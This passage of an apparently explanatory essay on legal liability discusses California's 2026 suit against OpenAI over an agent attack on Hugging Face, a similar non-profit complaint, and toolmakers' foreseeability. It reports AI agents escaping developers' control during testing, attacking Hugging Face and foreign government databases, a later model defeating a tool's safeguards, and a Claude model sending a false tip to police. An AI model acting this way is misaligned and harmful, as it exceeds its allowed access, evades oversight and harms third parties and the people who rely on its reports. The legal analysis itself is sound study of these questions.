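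The toolmaker's excuse that it could not foresee the harm is also getting weaker. A company that released such a tool in 2023 might not have expected a later model to defeat its safeguards. After the incidents of 2026, any toolmaker should expect this, even if it can't predict the method. A toolmaker could block its tool from running with models the company hasn't tested. Model suppliers could announce upgrades and keep the old versions available for a while.

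### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, so the court may soon have to decide how much a developer should have foreseen. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it ran such tests under strict control.

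The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. Neither law requires the state to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face, or the court to decide what the agents intended. The state avoids the responsibility gap by suing over the company's own decisions and statements.

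This approach has weaknesses. A break-in at one company may not look like a danger to the public, which is perhaps why the complaint also describes attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases that held health information. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these. The claim about misleading statements also depends on what OpenAI promised, so a developer that made no promises about safety would be harder to sue on that ground, even if its tests were just as dangerous.

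In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company's spokesman also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and to its stronger safeguards. The first argument may not help OpenAI much, because a problem that every laboratory knows about is foreseeable. OpenAI's staff had also seen warning signs for two months, which weakens the better defence that nobody could have foreseen this particular attack.

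California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants the company and its associated foundation to each pay a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation. The total depends on what counts as a violation. Counting 80 incidents would bring the penalties to $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, while counting a million misled customers would bring them to $5 billion. The orders could matter more than the money, since they might set out how a developer must isolate and monitor its tests.

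No court has yet ruled on the claims in California's case. A few days before the state sued, four non-profit groups prepared a similar complaint under the Unfair Competition Law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the false tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police, among other incidents. Both cases concern companies that a California court can reach, so neither would do much about a ransomware gang abroad or a foreign army's agent in a port.
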